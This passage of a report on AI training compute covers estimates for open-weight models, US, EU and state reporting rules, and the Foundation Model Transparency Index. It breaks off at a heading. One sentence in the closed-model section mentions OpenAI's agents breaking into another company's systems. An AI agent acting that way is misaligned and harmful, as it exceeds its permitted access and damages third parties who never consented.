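| GLM-5 (February 2026) | 40 / 744 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | Method, no total |
| Nemotron 3 Super (March 2026) | 12 / 120 billion | 25 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | Method and some training tasks |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion / 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Method: specialist models, then distillation |
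| Solar Open 2 (July 2026) | 15 / 250 billion | 10 trillion | 9.0 × 10^23 | Method: distillation from twelve specialists |

Open-weight developers still commonly publish token counts, so outsiders can usually estimate pretraining compute. OpenAI, the exception, gave no token count for gpt-oss-120b but did publish a figure of 2.1 million H100-hours. At 30 to 50% utilisation, those hours would amount to 2.2 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The model has only 5.1 billion active parameters, so using all of that compute for pretraining would mean 73 to 122 trillion tokens, at least twice as many as any other developer in the table reports. Either the chips ran well below the usual utilisation or reinforcement learning took a large share of the time, but OpenAI has not published enough to determine which.

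The last column has far fewer numbers, which matters more now that post-training can take a larger share of compute. DeepSeek spent less than 0.2% of V3's chip time on post-training. In late 2025, Ai2 spent about 113,000 GPU-hours just on extending the reinforcement learning for its 32-billion-parameter model. That is about 15% of the pretraining time, assuming the GPUs were H100s and pretraining ran at 40% utilisation.

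DeepSeek trained V4's base model into separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding, using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and then distilled the specialists into one model. The formula's result for V4-Pro is 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the model very likely exceeds it once reinforcement learning and attention are included, though outsiders can't tell by how much. DeepSeek gave V3's chip-hours in the abstract of its V3 report and the cost in the introduction, but it gave neither figure in the abstract or introduction of its V4 report.

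Reusing earlier models also complicates estimates of training compute. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5, released in early 2026, by training K2's base model on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. Counting only the new tokens would miss half of the pretraining. The problem is probably minor for Solar Open 2, which inherited only 2.3% of its parameters from its predecessor. Its report also distinguishes a pool of 20 trillion tokens from the 10 trillion that Upstage used for training. Using the size of the pool by mistake would double the compute estimate.

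The most complete disclosures tend to come with small models. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that its developers trained entirely on AMD chips. They released its weights, training settings, data mixtures and code, so an outsider with enough chips could repeat the training and measure the compute directly. But the model has only 2.8 billion active parameters, about a seventeenth as many as V4-Pro, so outsiders can learn little from it about the engineering of the largest runs.

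### Llama 4 and Muse

Meta published less about Llama 4 than about Llama 3. It released Scout and Maverick in April 2025 with a blog post and a model card, but no technical report like the one for Llama 3. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a summary by outsiders, therefore relies on model cards and partners' documentation for the specifications.

The Llama 4 model card still contained the essential numbers, which appear on Microsoft's page for cloud customers, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick each have 17 billion active parameters.

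| Model | Tokens | Formula (FLOP) | H100-hours | Implied utilisation (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | About 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 | 5.0 million | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2.38 million | 26% |

These rates are well below Llama 3.1's. Splitting a model into many experts can make it harder to keep chips busy, and the formula may leave out some computation, such as image processing. A full report might have explained the difference, but the two methods still agree within about a factor of two.

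Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gave Meta credit for disclosing token counts but not training compute, because Meta reported chip-hours rather than FLOP. It also noted that Meta had not disclosed the number of chips or how long the runs lasted. The hardware formula requires neither figure when the developer gives total chip-hours, so Llama 4's training compute is much easier to estimate than the report might suggest.

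A bigger change came in April 2026, when Meta introduced Muse Spark as a closed model. *Life After Llama*, a newsletter article, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that it could now match Maverick's capabilities with "over an order of magnitude less compute".

Readers could mistake this for a statement about Muse Spark's total training compute. A tenth of Maverick's total is about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta later reported 42 billion active parameters for version 1.2 of Muse Spark. A model of that size would reach that total after fewer than 0.9 trillion tokens, far fewer than any count reported in the table of ten models above. If the original Muse Spark was a similar size, Meta must have meant the compute needed to match Maverick, and Muse Spark's total could be many times higher.

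Meta released the weights of Muse Spark on 15 October 2026, which made the model's active parameter count public. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives 816 billion total parameters and 42 billion active, but no token count, chip-hours or training compute. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the version as 1.2. From the announcement, outsiders can calculate only that training used 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens. The model would pass the EU's compute threshold at about 40 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Scout, so it could be above or below the threshold.

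Meta had released its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, three days earlier and kept them closed. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes them as built on "larger, stronger base models" than Muse Spark and names the data centre where Meta trained them, but doesn't state their size. In July 2024, Meta had published the size, token count and compute of its best model. By late 2026, it was announcing only parameter counts, for a model that was no longer its best.

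Alibaba also keeps some of its best models closed. It announced Qwen3-Max in September 2025 with more than 1 trillion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, but it did not state how many parameters were active or release the weights, which would have let outsiders work out the number. If the active share were about 3%, as in Kimi K2, training a 1-trillion-parameter model on that many tokens would have taken about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. At 9%, as in Qwen3-235B, it would have taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

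### How far these figures apply to closed models

Open-weight models are a poor guide to the size of the largest training runs. Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has the largest training compute total in the table of ten models. Judging by these models alone, the largest runs had shrunk to about a quarter of that size by 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for the closed Grok-3, released in early 2025, is 12 times Llama 3.1's total and 47 times V4-Pro's. The gap is probably narrower for many other closed models, since Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP.

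The figures are more useful for estimating compute from chip time. If a closed developer's chip-hours leaked, an analyst could multiply them by roughly 23 to 43% of the chip's peak 16-bit throughput, the range found in runs by Meta and DeepSeek. The estimate would be uncertain by a factor of about two. But this range comes from only a few runs on closely related Nvidia chips. Google trains on TPUs, and Anthropic uses hardware from Google and Amazon. Newer chips and number formats would need their own measurements.

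Test scores are a less reliable way to estimate a closed model's compute from open models, because developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same compute. The formula gives 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining V4-Flash, the smaller of DeepSeek's V4 models, or about three-quarters of V3's total. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4-Flash beat the base version of V3.2, a successor to V3 with the same parameter counts, on most benchmarks. If one company's efficiency can change this much in about 18 months, a closed model with the same score as an open one could have used far more compute or far less.

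*DeepSeek-V4* estimates that V4-Pro trails the best closed models by three to six months on reasoning tests. This gap in capability cannot be read as a gap in compute, because a closed developer could have reached the same level earlier by spending more, by using better methods, or both.

Distillation makes the comparison harder still, because the formula counts only the student's training. *The Llama 4 herd* (Meta, 2025) says that Scout and Maverick benefited from a teacher, Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters, 17 times as many as either student. Behemoth therefore needed about 17 times as much compute for each training token, and none of it is included in the totals for Scout and Maverick. Meta's licence also lets other developers use Llama 4's outputs to improve their own models. A student's published total can therefore be accurate but omit much of the compute that produced its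 abilities.

Researchers can also use open-weight models to help estimate the size of closed ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates parameter counts from how much factual knowledge a model can recall, and compares closed models such as GPT-5 with open ones such as Kimi K2.6. Such methods need models of known size for calibration, and the large ones come mostly from open-weight developers. Even a good estimate of total parameters would not give the share of parameters that are active or the number of training tokens.

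## Reporting training compute to governments since 2023

Governments can require developers of closed models to report training compute figures that outsiders can only estimate. The United States began doing so under an executive order of October 2023, which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act has required such reporting since August 2025. Neither the United States nor the EU appears to have published any training compute figures reported under these rules. Laws in California and New York require developers to publish reports on their largest models, but the reports don't have to include compute.

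| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Threshold for models | Who gets the information | What the public learns about compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 operations | Commerce Department | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | At most, which models are on an official list |
| California SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | 10^26 operations | The public and a state agency | No figure required |
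| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 10^26 operations | The public and a state office | No figure required |

### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023 under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. In the order, Biden instructed the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report (Federal Register, 2023).

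Companies developing or planning to develop powerful general-purpose models had to report their training activities, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Anyone with a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

Until the department set its own criteria, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The threshold for clusters was a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would reach the model threshold in about a month:

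10^26 ÷ (10^20 per second × 40%) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

Biden also told the department to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented computing power to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The government would then have learned about some training runs from cloud companies as well as from developers.

### The survey and the proposed rule

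The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a rule requiring regular follow-up reports (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, a company would email the bureau if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

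The bureau's list of topics for these questions covers training activities, security, ownership of the weights and safety tests, but not the exact amount of compute. Officials could have asked for a total, but in the email itself developers only had to report that a run would exceed 10^26 operations, which gives a minimum but no upper limit.

The proposal did specify that a multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations, as in the parameter formula. It defined training to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. It also required companies to state a cluster's speed without sparsity, a chip feature that skips zeros and can double the advertised speed.

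No figures from the survey appear to have been published. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to release such answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. The closest thing to a public result is the bureau's assessment that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. That range is wide for an agency that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, and the bureau may have kept it wide to protect respondents.

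The bureau also stated, citing an article by Epoch AI, that the 10^26 threshold was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use". Its officials had confidential answers from the companies but used outside estimates when they had to explain themselves in public.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The duty to report to the government ended that day, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. The bureau had never finalized its rule (ARI, *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*). A further order (Federal Register, 2025) directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any actions they had taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy.

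The requirement therefore ended just as models began to reach the threshold. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 FLOP, came out a few weeks later. xAI must have done much of the training while Biden's order was in force, so the Commerce Department may have a report on it.

The AI Diffusion Framework, another Biden rule from January 2025, used the same threshold for a different purpose. According to Kumar and Manning, it would have placed requirements on "controlled models" trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

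### What the EU AI Act requires

Two compute thresholds apply under the AI Act. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the European Commission's guidelines. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if it took more than this to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The higher one, 10^25 FLOP, is in the Act itself. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold is among the most capable and so poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties on safety testing, security and reporting serious incidents.

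The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission. The Commission's *Article 52* sets the deadline at two weeks after the model passes the threshold, or after it becomes known that it will. The notice must contain enough information to show that the model has passed the threshold or will do so. Erben and colleagues recommended that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pretraining, since by then they have a good idea of the run's size. The Commission could then know about a model months before the public does.

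A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also classify a model that falls below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds. If it does, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new evidence.

Developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation, whether or not the model passes 10^25 FLOP. Prighter's *Annex XI* reproduces the list of required contents, which includes the model's architecture, number of parameters, number of data points, training time, and the computational resources used for training, such as the number of FLOP. An official with the complete file could calculate training compute from these details, as anyone could for GPT-3 in 2020.

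But the file stays with the developer until the Commission's AI Office or a national authority asks for it. The Commission may therefore have no compute figure for a model trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP unless it has requested one. Some developers of open-weight models below the systemic-risk threshold don't have to keep the file.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, includes a Model Documentation Form where developers record training compute and how they measured it. The AI Office and national authorities are entitled to this information, but companies that build products on the model are not. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing what they have documented, but doesn't require it. A separate public form covers training data and gives only broad size ranges.

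### Enforcement and confidentiality in the EU

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year, the AI Office received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the documentation may never cover older models retired before then.

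Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and order a developer to withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A developer can also be fined for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information. This gives figures reported to the Commission a big advantage over leaks and informal remarks, whose sources usually face no penalty for getting a number wrong.

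The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also asked developers of systemic-risk models about their extra duties. The requests and answers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the office asked for compute totals.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, sets out how inspections work. It lets officials ask for a model's source code and weights, and for access to the computers that run it. To check a compute total, officials would still need the developer's records, because they can't determine the number of training tokens from the weights.

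Checking that a developer has declared all its large runs is harder than checking one declared total. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the results of the two compute formulas, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters. The AI Office has since opened a channel for whistleblowers.

The July regulation also bars the Commission from disclosing business secrets obtained in proceedings that could lead to a fine, except in limited circumstances. Outside experts who evaluate models must keep the information confidential too. A company under investigation can see the documents the Commission relies on, with other companies' secrets removed. Named outside lawyers and experts can read the full versions if they promise not to show them to the company.

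The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) describes the law's main delays, which concern high-risk uses of AI, not general-purpose models. The Commission's updated text of Article 52, dated 27 July 2026, marks no changes to the notification rules.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. Even a complete list would not show exactly which models passed 10^25 FLOP, because it could include models listed for other reasons and omit models above the threshold if the Commission had accepted their developers' arguments.

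### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Before releasing one, a developer must publish a report with details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. The law does not require any of these documents to state the total compute used in training.

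SB 53 requires reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but companies also publish safety reports on smaller models, so a report is weak evidence that a model passed that threshold. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. If it counts compute as California does, the law doesn't require reports on those models, although Anthropic publishes them anyway.

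New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. The act uses the same threshold as California's law and likewise doesn't require developers to publish training compute. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will handle part of the enforcement.

State disclosure laws also face federal opposition. In *Executive Order 14365* (2025), Trump directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. xAI is making a similar argument in court against California's separate law on training data. A state that required developers to publish compute figures would probably face the same objection, though a single number is easier to defend as a neutral fact than a description of a company's data.

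### Other proposals

The federal government returned to overseeing advanced models in June 2026, but on a voluntary basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that Executive Order 14409 creates a category of "covered frontier models" without requiring developers to get a licence or approval. Officials would get early access to new models for up to 30 days, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. They could use that time to test for security risks, but testing a finished model does not show how much compute was used to train it.

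In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would set up an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part before releasing such a system. The bill would give officials access to training information but would not necessarily make any of it public.

Heim and Koessler cite an early draft of an AI law in China that also used training compute as one of several criteria for "critical AI", which would be subject to stricter security requirements.

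### Why confidential reports don't restore the public record

Confidential reporting helps regulators but does almost nothing for people who track compute from public sources. The EU may already have better figures for some closed models than Epoch AI does, but Epoch AI can't use those confidential figures to correct wrong estimates in its database. Researchers who forecast how many models will pass the thresholds still have to start from that database.

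Even for governments, notifications don't automatically form a consistent series. The American survey began in 2024, and the reporting ended a year later. The EU's notifications began in August 2025 and cover only models above 10^25 FLOP that fall under EU law. A developer that trains a model for its own use, or sells it only outside Europe, may never have to notify the Commission. An official who wanted to measure growth since 2020 would need Epoch AI's estimates for most of the period.

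Regulators could use their data to test outsiders' methods of estimating compute. For example, the AI Office could compare the reported totals with Epoch AI's estimates and publish only the typical error. The public would then know how far to trust the estimates without seeing any company's figure. None of the laws described here requires such a comparison.

### The case for keeping the figures secret

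The case for secrecy is strongest for planned training runs. If a company's notice that it would start a run above 10^26 operations within six months became public, rivals could estimate roughly when to expect a new model and how much the company was investing. The news could also move share prices, and spies and thieves would learn which company was about to have model weights worth stealing. The American bureau called the information it wanted to collect "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

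Confidentiality may also produce better reports. Companies that expect their reports to be published have a reason to interpret the rules narrowly, report late or choose the counting method that gives the most flattering total. They can be more open with a regulator that has promised confidentiality, particularly about failed training runs or models they decided not to release.

The training compute total for a released model is less sensitive, because rivals can already test the model and see what the company charges for it. The total would still give them some clue to the company's strategy, but leading companies published far more than this from 2018 to 2022.

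### Delayed, rounded or combined figures

Regulators could reduce the remaining risk by delaying publication. A figure published a year after a model's release would reveal little about the developer's current plans, but it would still help researchers measure growth over several years. DeepMind published its figures for Gopher a year after training it, and other researchers still found them useful.

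Rounding would also protect companies while making trend data only slightly less accurate. A regulator could put each model in a band, such as 10^25 to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP or 3.2 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. An outsider who assumed the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale would then be wrong by a factor of 1.8 at most. Epoch AI's confidence label for GPT-4 allows for an error of a factor of 31.

The effect on a growth rate would be smaller still. If compute grew fivefold a year for four years, an analyst using only the first and last models would estimate growth of between 3.7-fold and 6.7-fold a year, even if both models were at the worst possible points in their bands. Using more models would usually narrow that range.

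Combined figures would only partly hide individual companies' compute use, because a few large runs make up much of the total. In the data that Kumar and Manning examined, the largest run usually accounted for 10 to 50% of the compute used for all the notable models of its year. If a regulator announced a combined total of 10^27 FLOP, readers could guess that the largest run used between 10^26 and 5 × 10^26. A company could narrow the range further by subtracting the compute used for its own models. A regulator could instead publish the number of models in each compute band, without naming them.

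California's law takes this approach to serious safety incidents. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual reports with anonymised, combined information about them. The legislature could add data on training compute to those reports, but the office would first have to collect it.

### Counting compute consistently

Published totals would be comparable only if developers counted the same things. The main rules all include pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI notes that Biden's order, unlike the EU's rules, left out the compute used to generate synthetic data. Epoch AI also excludes this compute from its own estimates.

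Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can push a model over a threshold. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating this data took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget. If a developer spent 9 × 10^24 FLOP on training and another quarter of that on synthetic data, there would be two correct figures for the same model. The EU's approach would give 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, and Epoch AI would list 9 × 10^24, which is below it.

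Official totals can also miss the compute behind distillation. Epoch AI found that current policies typically count only the compute used to train the student model, not the compute used to train and run the teacher model. Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, raise the same problem.

Erben and colleagues propose counting all compute that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters, unless a rule specifically excludes it. They also warn that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a revised one. If a company retrains a model every few weeks, a published total would need a version number and date.

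Even a consistently counted total of training compute would not measure ability consistently. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training that turned GPT-4o into OpenAI's reasoning model o1 probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, assuming that o1 was built on GPT-4o. That training, along with more time to reason before answering, raised the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 48% to 77%. Erben and colleagues would therefore use thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, rather than to track a fixed level of ability over time.

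Reporting separate totals for pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data would solve much of the problem of deciding what to count, because readers could add up whichever parts they needed. DeepSeek published a similar breakdown for V3, in chip-hours. But a breakdown also shows how a company divides its compute between training methods, which rivals would find more useful than a single total.

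## Who still disclosed what by 2026

Because governments keep developers' reports confidential, outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies' transparency out of 100 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The 2025 edition, by Wan and colleagues, reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025.

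About two-thirds of the decline in 2025 occurred because the researchers scored a different set of companies. But on training compute, Google earned only one of nine possible points, and OpenAI and Anthropic earned none.

### How the index works

For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each of 13 companies and its main model as of May 2025. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and compute, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company polices that use. Each "yes" earns one point, so publishing terms of use counts as much as publishing training compute.

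Seven companies each answered the questions in a report. For the other six, the researchers compiled one from public documents. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then correct the results or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

The researchers also had an AI agent search for information they had missed about the six companies that didn't submit reports. It found a lot about usage policies, but at most one extra item per company about data, compute and other inputs. An overlooked document is therefore unlikely to explain Anthropic's score of zero for compute.

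The nine compute questions ask for:

- the compute used in the final training run
- the total including experiments
- the length of the run
- the type and number of chips
- who provided the computers
- energy use
- carbon emissions
- water use
- how the company divides compute among its teams

In the table, the last column applies the two formulas and is not part of the index.

| Company and model | Overall score | Compute score | Can outsiders get a training compute figure? |
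|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 100% | Yes, stated |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | 100% | Yes, stated |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 22% | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 0% | No |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 11% | No |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | 11% | No |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 0% | No |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 44% | Yes, from parameters and tokens |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 22% | Yes, from parameters and tokens |
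| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | 11% | Yes, from parameters and tokens |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | 0% | No |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 11% | Only from informal statements |
| Midjourney, V7 | 14 | 0% | No |

One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 instead, but only the higher scores match the published average.

The average compute score was 26%. IBM and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, earned 18 of the 30 points awarded. The other 11 companies averaged 12%, and more than half of their points were for naming their compute provider. Google, Amazon, Alibaba and xAI earned only that point, by disclosing that they used their own machines.

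The index's compute score is a poor guide to whether outsiders can calculate a model's training compute. Alibaba scored 11%, the same as Google, but it had published Qwen 3's active parameter count and number of training tokens, which the index counts under other headings. Outsiders could get a pretraining compute figure for five of the 13 models, and Writer's was the only closed model among those five.

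A company can also score highly without disclosing every number, because it can earn a point by stating that it lacks a figure, such as its cloud provider's energy use, and naming who has it. IBM and Writer did disclose the compute for their final training runs.

IBM and Writer both train fairly small models. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. Writer spent about $6 million on compute. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $2 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP and $6 million about 4.3 × 10^24, both well below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models that Epoch AI estimates took the most compute.

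### How much of the fall is real

Stanford CRFM's web page for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell 17 points from 2024, but the two averages cover different groups of companies. The published scores and changes are enough to separate the groups, except that they don't include AI21 Labs' exact 2024 score, which was less than 10 points above its 2025 score.

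| Companies | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year | 58 | 41 |
| The nine scored in both years | About 55 | 49 |
| The five scored only in 2024 | Over 60 | – |
| The four scored only in 2025 | – | 21.5 |

The nine companies scored in both years lost only five or six points on average. The rest of the drop in the overall average came from replacing five fairly open developers with DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney.

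This smaller fall combines large changes in both directions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other seven companies lost about 14 points on average. The biggest losses were at Mistral (37), Meta (29) and OpenAI (14).

Wan and colleagues also changed the questions, keeping only nine of the 100 as they were. They wrote 55 new questions and made the other 36 by revising, splitting or merging older ones. Some became harder. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for describing its model as capable of "text generation". Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for after pretraining. A company that disclosed exactly as much as before could therefore have lost points.

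The number of companies that wrote their own reports also fell, from all 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025. Reports written by companies scored about twice as high as those the researchers compiled, partly because a company can use its report to publish facts for the first time. On 59% of the 34 questions about inputs, only companies that wrote their own reports earned points. Mistral and Anthropic wrote theirs in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably explains some of Mistral's fall.

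The same effect inflated the earlier rise from 37 to 58. The 2023 edition used only public information. The following year, companies wrote their own reports and disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. Several revealed their training compute or hardware for the first time. Some of the 2024 improvement may have lasted only while companies were willing to write these reports.

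Companies' growing reluctance to take part in the Foundation Model Transparency Index is itself a sign of declining openness. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies contacted (74%) agreed to take part, compared with seven of 23 (30%) in 2025. Companies that decline may still disclose some training details. Nvidia declined, but it publishes parameter and token counts for its Nemotron models. Another company said its team was too busy to take part.

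### Figures that companies stopped publishing

The best evidence of a real decline comes from companies that answered a question one year and not the next. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported its training compute (6.00 × 10^23 FLOP), training tokens (1.2 trillion), energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it gave none of these figures for its newer model. Its hardware description also became vaguer, going from 768 A100s and 2,048 TPUv4s to "about 1,500 processors", roughly 60% of them from Nvidia.

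OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Anyone could download Mistral's main 2024 model, but its Medium 3 model was closed.

Wan and colleagues also list Meta, which reported using 16,000 A100s in 2024. In 2025 it reported 7.38 million H100-hours but not the number of chips. This change made compute easier to track, because it can be estimated directly from chip-hours.

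Of these changes, only AI21's removed a published compute total. The most important losses came before the index's first edition in October 2023, so the index can't measure them. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training details that March, and Google withheld PaLM 2's that May.

### The reasons companies gave

Some companies explained their refusals to disclose. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions the same way, saying that the information was proprietary and that the company was protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property.

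Google endorsed the Frontier Model Forum's method for measuring training compute but declined to publish the resulting total. It was mainly concerned that competitors could combine a FLOP total with parameter counts and other details to work out its approach. It also cited security risks from reverse engineering.

AI21's figures from 2024 show how this could work. Its compute and token count are enough to estimate the size of the model:

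6.00 × 10^23 ÷ (6 × 1.2 × 10^12) ≈ 83 billion active parameters

Google is right that competitors could learn more from these numbers together than separately, but that is a weak reason for withholding all of them. If Google published only the compute total, competitors could not tell whether it had trained a large model on fewer tokens or a smaller one on more.

### What the AI Index counted

According to the 2026 edition of the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 (84%) without their training code. Leading companies also withheld parameter counts, dataset sizes and the length of training.

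IBM was the only company in the Transparency Index to release the code for training its model. Neither compute formula uses code, though, so outsiders could still calculate compute for DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba. The other omissions hinder compute estimates more, because the formulas need those figures.

### The leading closed models of 2026

Companies still publish many documents about their models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 16 Gemini model cards that the company published or updated between January and early November 2026, including one for Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* refers readers to a system card for detailed safety results.

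These documents can be very detailed about how a model behaves. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later. The company clarified which alignment tests it had built after training, and how one test related to the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that July.

System cards also help outsiders count training runs. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights, with extra safeguards on Fable 5. The *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also describes two configurations of one model. Anyone who treated each product name as a separate training run would count the same compute twice.

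Other statements about training are much less precise. Anthropic called Fable 5's training data a "proprietary mix", the phrase it had used for Claude 4 a year earlier. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promised more essential information than previous cards and named Google's TPUs as the training hardware. SpaceXAI disclosed that it had given Grok 4.6 supplemental training on anonymised data from Cursor, a coding tool.

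The table gives statements about models closely related to the newest ones, with the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro for comparison. The grades, from the AI Accountability Lab, rate the transparency and usefulness of each model's EU training-data summary.

| Newest model | Related model | What the developer disclosed about training | EU summary grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | Data from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data | C, D+ |
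| GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | More than 10 trillion text tokens, with Common Crawl as a source | C+, D+ |
| Gemini 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google's TPUs | C+, C |
| Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.5 | More than 10 trillion text tokens | C, C |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active), 33 trillion tokens | D+, D+ |

None of the statements about the four closed models gives a parameter count, chip count or compute total. The 10 trillion token figure is only the bottom of the highest range on the EU form.

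Facts about one version also may not apply to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra could be GPT-6 Astra with more reinforcement learning, or it could come from a new pretraining run. In the first case, researchers would add the extra compute to GPT-6 Astra's total, but in the second they would need a new total.

### What the EU's summaries added

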